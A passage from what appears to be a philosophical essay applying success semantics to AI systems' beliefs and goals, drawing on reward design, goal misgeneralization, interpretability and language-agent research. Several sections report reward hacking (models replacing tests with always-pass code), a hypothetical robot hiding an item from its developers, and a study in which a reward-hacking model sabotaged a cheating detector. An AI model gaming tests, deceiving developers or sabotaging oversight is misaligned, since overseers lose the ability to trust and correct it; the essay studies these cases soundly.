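| Rewarded only for eating worms | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded mostly for moves it had not made recently | 0.0745 |
| Without the limitation, able to keep track of where it had looked | 0.1153 |

The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limitations would gain nothing from a different reward, but every agent that engineers build has some of them.

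The designer's intention is ambiguous here, because the designer wants the bird to eat worms and also wants it to seek novelty as a way of getting them. Suppose the bird has a state that sends it into a corridor it hasn't visited for a while. If success means eating a worm, the state is about worms and is often false, because the worm is often elsewhere. If success means doing something new, the state is about where the bird has been and is nearly always true. The second reading explains the bird's movements much better, since the bird can't see the worms.

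### Too many designers, or none

The crate robot's developers all wanted the same thing, but real developers often don't. Suppose that one of them wants the robot to find crates and another wants it to check lamps. On the day of the empty room, L is false by the first wish and true by the second. Taking a vote won't always help. Three developers who each rank finding crates, checking lamps and keeping quiet might have the following preferences:

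- Ann: crates, lamps, quiet
- Ben: lamps, quiet, crates
- Cal: quiet, crates, lamps

A majority of the developers prefers crates to lamps, another majority prefers lamps to quiet, and a third prefers quiet to crates. Since these preferences run in a circle, no reward function can express them. The developers could settle the matter by signing a specification. L would then have a definite content, but the robot would be the same if they had signed a different one.

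Automatic methods can also write a reward that nobody had in mind. For example, a search found the figure of −0.05 for a hungry and thirsty agent. In *REvolve* (2024), a language model writes a population of reward functions for a task such as driving, and each one is used to train a policy in simulation. People compare pairs of the resulting drives and comment on them, without needing an opinion about the reward functions themselves. The language model then uses their comments to refine the most successful functions.

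A defender can say that the intention is still there, in the standard by which people choose among rewards. This works for *REvolve*, though the standard is spread over many people's reactions to particular drives. It becomes less convincing as people do less of the judging. If a second language model compared the drives, people might intend only that the system drive well, by whatever standard that model applies. If nobody designed the process, as with natural selection, there is no intention, and success semantics would need a different source of desires for animals than for machines.

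### When the system works against its designers

A system can depart from its designers' intention very skilfully. *Reward Function Design* mentions a boat in the game *Coast Runners* that gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want, and code-writing systems that could earn points by replacing their tests with a line that always reports success. Suppose a model replaces its tests in this way because it has registered where the test file is. Its developers wanted working code and don't get it. If success means giving the developers what they wanted, the model's state about the file helped to cause a failure, and we have no reason to call that state accurate. But the cheating worked because the model was right about where the file was.

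The proposal gives even stranger results for deception. Imagine a robot with a state, N, that arises when nobody is nearby and makes the robot hide the crate in a cupboard. Its developers want to find the crate. By the principle for beliefs, N's truth condition is whatever would make hiding the crate lead to their finding it. Hiding the crate would lead to that if somebody were watching the robot. So the proposal implies that N means somebody is nearby, even though N arises when nobody is.

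A defender could make an exception for disloyal systems and interpret them by their own desires. But if a system has its own desires when it disobeys, it presumably has some when it obeys, and we should use those instead. The developers' wish would then give the right content only when it happened to match what the system wanted. Dennett's capsule robot illustrates the same point. If another robot persuaded it to abandon you, we would explain what it did next by its new aim, even though you built it for the old one.

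### Borrowed meaning in language models

The case for derived content looks stronger for language models because they produce words, which already had meanings before the models existed. A model's output could get its meaning from the developers' intentions or from the people who wrote the training text.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's sentences can be true because its designers built it to give true answers. It compares ChatGPT to a thermostat that displays "70.3 F", which can display a truth without having any intentions because its makers designed it to do so. Similarly, when a bank's computer sends an offer to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer although nobody at the bank is thinking of him.

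The philosopher Steffen Koch instead traces a language model's reference back through its training texts. On Saul Kripke's picture, a name refers to someone because each speaker uses it as earlier speakers did, in a chain that goes back to the person named. Koch holds that a language model joins such chains because its design makes it use words as its training texts do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses the texts only as data about word sequences, as someone might count how often philosophy books contain the word "and". This comparison is too dismissive, because a model has to keep track of who did what to predict the next word well, while a count of "and" ignores everything the books are about. The essay itself accepts that a model that came into existence by accident, without training on human writing, would not state truths.

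Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the idea that meaning comes from the text. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make it. New sentences can borrow meaning too. For example, a program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the name has a history and the program preserved the structure of a sentence that someone wrote. They think a language model does something similar on a larger scale, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

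They also argue against relying on the developers' intentions. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. The crate robot raises the same problem, because two robots with identical weights could have developers who wanted different things.

But some words have no earlier use to fix what they refer to. When GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical figure and invent a new name for him, it described the life of "Marion Starlight", who was evidently Robespierre. Nobody had used that name for him before. The developers might have a general intention that covers new names, just as the maker of a thermometer intends it to show temperatures nobody has thought of. Lederman and Mahowald reject this because of the two teams, and suggest that the model may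 have intentions of its own. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning needs a speaker's intentions but deny that language models have them. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model can't settle this, partly because it encodes "bat" in the same way whichever is meant. It does so only at the first step. Later steps combine the word with its neighbours, so the internal state for a bat in a cave differs from the state for a bat in a cricket match. They could reply that these different states still allow many interpretations, as they say a model's states do in general. Success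 semantics would choose among those interpretations by what satisfies the model's desires, so we would still need to know what the model desires.

### The robot's belief or the developers' reading of it

Suppose the developers fit the crate robot with a screen that displays "The crate is on the left" whenever L arises. On the day of the empty room, the words are false, because English speakers gave them their meaning and the developers put them there. But if the robot is moved by a desire for lit rooms, L is true at that moment. The developers' intention gives the screen its content without giving L the same content.

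We should say the same when there is no screen. When the developers treat L as a sign that the crate is on the left, they are using the robot as a gauge, and that day the gauge is wrong. This is a sensible and nearly essential way to judge a product. But the developers' interpretation of L is not yet the robot's own belief, because it doesn't help explain what the robot does.

None of this depends on a sharp distinction between derived and original content. A designer's wish can become a system's own desire if she builds the system to aim at what she wants. The capsule robot starts out this way, since its plans are directed at protecting you. The robots in the lava experiments come close too. Each chooses its path by estimating what its designer wants, so a different estimate could change the path. If Rob worked this way and learned from Alice that it could safely cross lava, it might stop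 going around it. We could then attribute to Rob a desire for whatever Alice wants and beliefs about what that is, and Rob could be wrong about the lava because it was wrong about what she wants.

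## Learned goals that differ from the reward

The developers' wish can't serve as the robot's desire because it plays no part in what the robot does. The next candidate is the robot's learned goal, the outcome it steers towards, whether or not anybody intended it.

A learned goal can differ from the rewarded one even when the designers chose the right reward. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it reward in training. The crate robot would be an example if its counter had a pressure plate and the robot turned out to want the light.

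### The coin and the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of them used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

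An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view below.

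Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another version, the agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it then chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

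The researchers expect agents to learn such substitute goals when these are easier to learn than the rewarded goal or come up more often. For example, opening chests requires keys, so an agent can do well by collecting keys and occasionally visiting a chest.

### Correct rewards

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected further examples in which the reward was correct. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, it could often follow an expert that visited them in the right order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past reward as an observation,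 so it had the information needed to detect that something was wrong.

In another example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but give no reward. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't make this mistake, because their training had included time without monsters.

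Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour if the behaviour can be seen as performing the corresponding task well. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the definition doesn't require the system to represent any of them or to have a "desire". Success semantics requires a desire, so a goal that is consistent with the behaviour is only a candidate for that desire.

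### The same act as success and as error

On the day the room is empty, the robot walks through the left door. If its learned goal is the lit room, this is a success and L is true. If its learned goal is the crate, this is a mistake and L is false.

The CoinRun agent has more states, so we can see how far a change of goal affects its beliefs. Suppose one state arises when a monster is just ahead and makes the agent jump, while another keeps it running to the right. On a test level, it jumps over a monster, runs past the coin and reaches the end. Both states were true if the agent wanted to be as far right as possible, but if it wanted the coin, the state that kept it running was false once it had passed the coin.

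But the state about the monster can have the same content on either reading, because jumping helped the agent only if there was something to jump over, whichever goal it had. Langosco and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, from goals. In success semantics, this becomes a distinction between beliefs whose content stays the same across the candidate goals and beliefs whose content changes. We can be fairly sure what the agent believes about monsters without knowing what it wants, but not what it believes about where to go.

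### Wanting the coin or wanting the end

So far we have taken each goal as given, but nothing the agent does on the test level shows that it wants to reach the end of the level. It might want the coin and believe that the coin is at the end. The other examples are ambiguous in the same way.

| System | Right goal, wrong belief | Different goal |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | wants the coin, thinks it is at the end | wants to be at the end |
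| Mouse in the maze | wants the cheese, thinks it is in the corner | wants to be in the corner |
| Agent among the spheres | wants the right order, thinks the other player knows it | wants to follow the other player |

In some cases one reading is less plausible. The agent among the spheres received penalties, which were evidence that the other player didn't know the order. If it still believed that the other player knew, no amount of evidence could change that belief. Shah and colleagues also describe a case without any reward. The language model Gopher evaluated expressions such as j + o − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values, and the examples in its prompt all had two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it answered 8. Perhaps it wanted to do the sum and thought that 6 was an unknown, but it is easier to suppose that it aimed to ask at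 least one question before answering.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) relate an agent's behaviour, its goals and its model of the world. Planning derives the behaviour from the goals and the model. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals from the behaviour and the model. Richens and colleagues prove the remaining case, that the behaviour and the goals together determine a model of the world.

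Their agent accepts goals as inputs and achieves each of them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. An observer gives it a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which it tries for, since a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. Enough such choices reveal how probable the agent takes each outcome to be, much as Ramsey inferred strengths of belief from choices among gambles. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

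√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is how far it may fall short of the best agent. For a door that opens half the time and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

This result comes close to proving what success semantics assumes, that fixing an agent's desires fixes its beliefs. It also supports the requirement that desires vary. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover an agent's beliefs in this way if it is good only at goals about the very next step, and their theorem doesn't cover an agent with one fixed goal, like the crate robot. The proof also assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives, so it doesn't help us find out what the CoinRun agent wants.

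### Changing the setting

Separating things that always went together in training can help show which goal an agent learned. Moving the coin away from the end of the level does this, but an agent that still runs to the end might want either to go right or to reach the wall there. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. This is evidence against a desire for the wall, though one could still argue that the agent wants the coin and thinks it is a little further on.

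Varying the training changes the agent instead of revealing what it already wants. When only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more often. In the maze, however, the mouse kept relying on location until the area where cheese could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to find the useful levels automatically, favouring methods that train on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These are often the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The methods proved more robust than ordinary random variation, but they can choose only among levels the designer's program can generate.

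Shah and colleagues stress that many things stay the same throughout any training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Its goal might be to arrange whatever Alice prefers, or it might be to book restaurants, and nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

A changed setting also tests beliefs and goals together, even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and aims only at the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients' blood pressure and health. Then it has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that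 agree on all the statistics the AI has seen:

- On one model, A works for one in five of the new patients and B for four in five.
- On the other model, A works for four in five and B for two in five.

An AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A, although they want the same thing and behaved identically until then. An observer who expected B and saw A could easily make the mistake of concluding that the AI's goal had changed. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices. This is more likely when the new condition was already common in the old setting.

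### Looking inside the network

If behaviour leaves the question open, the network's internal states might settle it. Langosco and colleagues looked first at the critic that had guided the CoinRun agent's training. It gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But its values peaked just before the end wall, while the agent ran on through the wall when it could. The critic and the policy had therefore diverged, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

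*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the policy network of a mouse that Langosco's group had trained with cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activity that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity was high where the cheese was.

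The researchers then replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divided changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often made the mouse head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Actually moving the cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find.

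Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but under success semantics they look at least as much like beliefs. After the edit, the mouse behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else, as a person would if you had misinformed them about where it was. Subtracting the activity that the cheese normally adds often had the same effect as showing the network no cheese. In both cases, the mouse still goes where the channels indicate cheese. If it has a desire for cheese, that desire lies in how the rest of the network uses the channels.

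Success semantics needs a desire that can change while the belief stays the same, but an edit to these channels changes both at once. This is a problem for the reply that the channels serve as both belief and desire. They do pass Ward's test for representing an outcome to bring about, since the same activity leads the mouse to the same place by whatever route the maze allows.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, approached the question by examining a model's beliefs. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids presented as text, and trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and its target were on average less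 than two squares out. They then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, on average 57.9% were correct on the decoded one.

This suggests that many of the model's errors came from false beliefs and not from a different goal. The probe also avoids the circle between belief and desire, because it assigns content by correlation, much as Dretske's account does, without assuming anything about what the model wants. But there are only four possible moves, so some mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance. And when the researchers replaced the activity in single layers where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The probe may therefore have found information that the model holds but doesn't use, which wouldn't be a belief, because a belief has to help cause the action.

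Being able to address an AI system's beliefs and goals separately would be useful in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans with a biased reward model, improving its predictions may only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### The simplest explanation

When several pairs of belief and desire fit the robot's behavior, one could choose the simplest. If we say that the robot wants the light, we need only suppose that it can see the light, but if we say that it wants the crate, we must also suppose that it believes crates are always in lit rooms. We must then suppose that it keeps this belief no matter how many empty rooms it enters.

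Langosco and colleagues give each possible goal a prior probability, then raise or lower it according to how well the goal predicts the system's path. They also estimate the probability that the system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a "device", which only reacts to its immediate surroundings. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for its target's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for one that wandered until it reached a memorized path.

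The result depends on what we assume the system knows, as the crate robot shows. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.6 that the robot wants the crate and 0.4 that it wants the light, and assume it takes the wrong door by accident one time in twenty. On the day the light and crate are apart, the robot goes left, to the light.

- If we assume it knows where the crate is, a robot that wanted the crate would have gone left with a probability of only 0.05. The probability that it wants the light rises to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.03), or about 0.93.
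- If we assume it can only guess from the light, a robot that wanted the crate would have gone left with a probability of 0.95, just like one that wanted the light. The probability stays at 0.4.

In the grid calculation, Langosco and colleagues gave the agents the position of their target, which amounts to the first assumption. They add that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

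How simple a goal is also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. People would call the yellow line a line or a yellow thing. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than a thousand agents on a simpler version of that maze and concluded that they detected the target through one colour channel of the image. That is a very simple feature for a network, but people probably wouldn't have listed it among the mouse's likely desires. Repeating the training with different random numbers could also change which object an agent preferred, so the simplest goal isn't always the one that training produces.

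Worse, the simplest interpretation is often useless. We could say that the CoinRun agent wants to do whatever it does and has almost no beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude degenerate ones like this. To exclude them, we also need to assume, for example, that the system is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

### The distinctions that a goal requires

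The differences a system responds to are also evidence about its goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* argues that an agent's goals determine how it divides up the world. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her café from those that don't. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person sees various objects as cups because she could drink from any of them.

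In the formal version, a goal is a ranking of histories and lotteries over them, as it was for Bowling and colleagues. Histories that the goal ranks equally form a class, called a telic state. If a crate robot wanted only the lit room, all visits to lit rooms would fall into one class, with or without a crate. If it wanted the crate, it would need at least two classes.

We can therefore look for distinctions that a system would have no use for on one reading of its goal. The critic's insensitivity to the coin suggests that nothing in the critic is about coins, while the 11 channels in the mouse show that cheese affects it. But this evidence is better for ruling out a goal than for confirming one. A system that can't tell crates from empty space can hardly want crates, but a system may distinguish many things it doesn't care about. A language model, for example, learned most of its distinctions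 by predicting text, before it received any reward.

A ranking of experiences also concerns what the agent observes and does. A convincing picture of a crate would belong in the same class as a crate, as the imitation cherry did for someone who couldn't tell it from a real one. So the theory explains why an agent's concepts suit its goals, but on its own it doesn't show that the agent wants crates rather than experiences of them.

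*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, shows how hard it is to infer the goal. It reanalyses an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and poked their noses into a left or a right well for sugar water. One well gave the water sooner or gave more of it, and the experimenters occasionally changed which one without signalling the change. For each rat, the researchers worked out how much weight it gave to larger amounts, to shorter waits, and to the right side over the left. The weights for amounts and waits were much larger than for simulated rats that chose at random. But if a rat keeps going left after the left well has stopped giving more, the method may infer that it prefers the left, when perhaps it wants the larger amount and hasn't yet realized that the wells have changed.

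### Goals that depend on the situation

All this assumes that there is one learned goal. Mini and colleagues found that their mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, predictions based on three measurements of distance were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by, even after accounting for the length of the path. They conclude that it pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

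Success semantics can handle this, because people also want different things at different times. When the cheese is close, the channels that track it help to bring the mouse there, so their activity is true if and only if the cheese is where they indicate. When the cheese is far away, the channels still track it but have little effect on a mouse that is heading for the corner. The tracking can stay much the same while its influence on behaviour changes, which is some of the variation the crate robot lacked. The theory requires only that when a state helps to cause an action, it does so together with some definite desire.

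It is harder to determine the content of an agent's beliefs when it seems to have no such desire. The shield collectors' behavior fell between always wanting shields and wanting them only when there were monsters, and the agent in the game of keys and chests occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. We can invent a goal that exactly fits each agent's behavior, but the more exceptions the goal has, the closer it comes to a list of what the agent did. We can't use such a goal to identify failed actions, because every action counts as what the agent was after.

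Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that keeps learning while it chops down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. Until it became good at chopping, chopping faster always brought more reward. It then cut down nearly everything, got almost no reward for a long time, and only later learned to leave some trees standing. Because it kept learning, its goal changed, so a state that made it walk to the last tree might have succeeded by its original goal and failed by its later one.

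GPT-OSS-20B showed a milder example in experiments by Arghal and colleagues. When a maze had a locked door, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. If so, the key may have been a second, weaker goal, or the model may have falsely believed that it would need the key.

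### Broad dispositions from narrow rewards

In language models, training on one narrow task can change behaviour far beyond it. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of replies that contained insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. It didn't do so if users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. This training was supervised and used no reward, but that June OpenAI researchers found the same kind of spread when they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers in reinforcement learning.

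In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. They then trained it with reward on some of Anthropic's real training tasks, where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with people who had harmful purposes and to reason about harmful goals of its own. When they asked it to help build a detector for such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

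Nothing in the reward concerned detectors or harmful purposes. A habit of exiting tests early would not by itself explain why the model weakened the detector, so training seems to have taught it something more general. Højmark and colleagues' cheating models provide similar evidence, since they also came to favour whatever coding style they believed a grader liked.

This general thing seems more like a character trait than a desire. In the OpenAI study, Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the model's answers more harmful, and reducing it made them less harmful. The pattern influences the model in many different ways, but no particular outcome would count as satisfying it. A character trait makes some desires more likely in some situations. In the detector task, the trait might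 lead to a definite desire that the detector miss the cheating. We could then use success semantics to interpret a state that guided the sabotage. For example, the state might be true if and only if the detector relied on the examples that the model was spoiling.

After ordinary safety training on conversations, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks where it acted by itself. Whether a test found a good or a bad disposition would therefore have depended on the kind of situation tested, much as the mouse's choice depended on how far away the cheese was.

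When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated just as much, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewards and the rewarded actions were practically the same with or without this instruction, but with it the model could take itself to be following instructions rather than breaking a rule. This fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the action.

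If so, a model's beliefs during training help determine which desires it ends up with. A success semanticist would have to interpret those earlier beliefs before using the later desires, and could do so only through desires the model already had. For a language model, this leads back to a stage when it had only predicted text and had received no reward.

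## Goals stated in prompts and text

It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour which goal its training gave it. Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by building a system that takes its goal as an input alongside its observations. They can then change the goal and keep everything else the same, which a single fixed reward doesn't allow.

### A policy that takes its goal as an input

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained value functions that take both a situation and a goal as inputs. Each goal has its own reward, which they call a pseudo-reward. In the simplest case, the goal is a place, and the pseudo-reward is 1 for entering it and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows these estimates heads for whichever place is its goal. In a maze with four rooms, an agent using a network trained only on goals in three of the rooms could also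 reach goals in the fourth.

Schaul and colleagues leave aside the question of where goals come from, but their design suits success semantics well. The pseudo-reward marks a point at which the agent has got what it was after, even if getting there sooner counts for more. Pairing each input with a pseudo-reward fixes what the input stands for without appeal to the agent's beliefs. The input affects what the agent does, and it can change while the observation stays the same. Reward here gives a state its content as a desire, and nobody needs to compute the reward after training. The goals in the fourth room slightly complicate this, because the network never trained on a pseudo-reward for them. Their content has to come from the general correspondence between goal inputs and places, much as people understand sentences they have never heard.

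Suppose the developers rebuild the crate robot so that it takes one of two inputs, "find" or "avoid". One part of its network processes what the robot sees and another processes the goal, as in some of the 2015 networks, and the robot multiplies the results. When L arises, the first part produces 1 for going left and −1 for going right. The second part produces 1 for "find" and −1 for "avoid". The robot's estimates are then:

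- with "find": 1 for left and −1 for right, so it goes left
- with "avoid": −1 for left and 1 for right, so it goes right

L is the same in both cases, but the robot takes opposite actions. By Whyte's principle, L is true only if both actions would get the robot what it wanted.

| Behind the left door | Behind the right door | Going left finds a crate | Going right avoids crates | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
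| crate | nothing | yes | yes | true |
| crate | crate | yes | no | false |
| nothing | nothing | no | yes | false |
| nothing | crate | no | no | false |

If "find" were the only goal, L would have been true in the second row too. The extra goal makes L a belief about both doors. But the passages might cross, so L still isn't quite a belief about where the crate is unless the developers add the instruction to ring the bell as a third input.

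Giving the robot more goals doesn't settle whether those goals concern crates or light. On the day of the empty room, a robot with the input "find" goes left and finds nothing, while one with the input "avoid" goes right and walks into the crate. L is false in both cases if the inputs are about crates, and true in both if they are about lit rooms. To tell from behaviour which reading is right, the developers would again have to separate the light from the crate.

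### An agent built around a language model

Most people who give goals to AI systems now write them in ordinary language. When a system is to pursue such a goal over many steps, developers usually put a language model inside a larger program, and the result is called a language agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take as their main example the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that includes its occupation, relationships and goals. A crate robot on the same pattern would work like this:

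1. A file contains the goal, "Find the crate".
2. The program turns what the robot sees into a sentence, such as "Light shows under the left door", and adds it to a growing list of notes, the memory stream.
3. The program asks the language model which notes matter and picks out the relevant ones, perhaps "Yesterday the crate was in the lit room".
4. It asks the model for general conclusions and stores those too, for example "Crates are usually in lit rooms".
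5. It gives the model the goal and the selected notes and asks for a plan. The model writes "Go through the left door and look for the crate".
6. The robot carries out the plan, and what happens goes into the notes.

On the day the lit room is empty, this robot can write that down and try the other door. That would be better evidence of a desire for the crate than anything the original robot did.

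The model's weights don't change during any of this. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence against it, which might seem to rule out beliefs in a model with fixed weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that although the general knowledge stored in the weights may be fixed, the states that arise as the model reads its prompt can change in response to new evidence. The robot's notes carry these changes from one prompt to the next.

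### Beliefs and desires on the main theories

To find out whether AI systems can fare well or badly, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether language agents have desires. They apply the leading theories of desire to one agent in Smallville. Its backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

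- On narrow dispositionalism, beliefs and desires are dispositions to act and to form other mental states. The agent was disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about a party, given what it had observed.
- On interpretationism, the agent wants a party because that desire best explains its many conversations, which would otherwise have little to connect them.
- On representationalism, a belief or desire is an internal representation with the right effects. The agent's memory contains sentences about what it has seen and what it wants, and these sentences influence what it does. The authors conclude that the agents' "language of thought is English".
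- On the functionalism of the philosopher David Lewis, beliefs and desires are whatever plays the roles that common sense gives them. The programmers designed the agent's files to play those roles.

On a few theories, language agents may not fully have beliefs or desires. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent without conscious experience has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view such an agent would be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists define belief and desire by the roles they play in the scientific study of human minds, and language agents may be too unlike people to have states that play those roles.

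The argument is persuasive, but most of these theories don't give success semantics what it needs, which is a way to fix the content of desires independently of beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This is almost success semantics itself, and Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief. On his account, an agent could therefore have beliefs and desires even though many different belief-desire pairs fit its behaviour equally well. Representationalism does better because it identifies the desire with a particular sentence that anyone can read.

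### Whether words can supply the first meanings

"Find the crate" has a satisfaction condition in English because English speakers use "crate" for crates. It doesn't follow that the agent wants a crate. Suppose the word "crate" leads the agent to plan how to reach lit rooms. The sentence is still about crates, but the agent walks past them to reach lit rooms.

A written goal can therefore help to interpret the agent's beliefs only if something inside the model already connects the word "crate" with crates. If that connection is a belief that "crate" refers to crates, this belief also needs a desire to give it content, and the account of belief and desire is circular again. So the written goal can't be what first gives the agent's beliefs their content.

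One reply, that the model borrows its meanings from the human text it learned from, may well explain what its words mean. But the states that guide a system can differ in content from the words it produces. The crate robot's screen could display a false sentence while the state that guided the robot was true. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish whether a system has a mind from whether its output is meaningful. Someone who recites French phonetically still has beliefs, whatever the French sentences mean when she says them.

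They look instead for meaning in the model's internal states, and several of the theories they consider don't rely on desire. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a probe to read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model apparently kept track of the board because doing so helped it predict moves.

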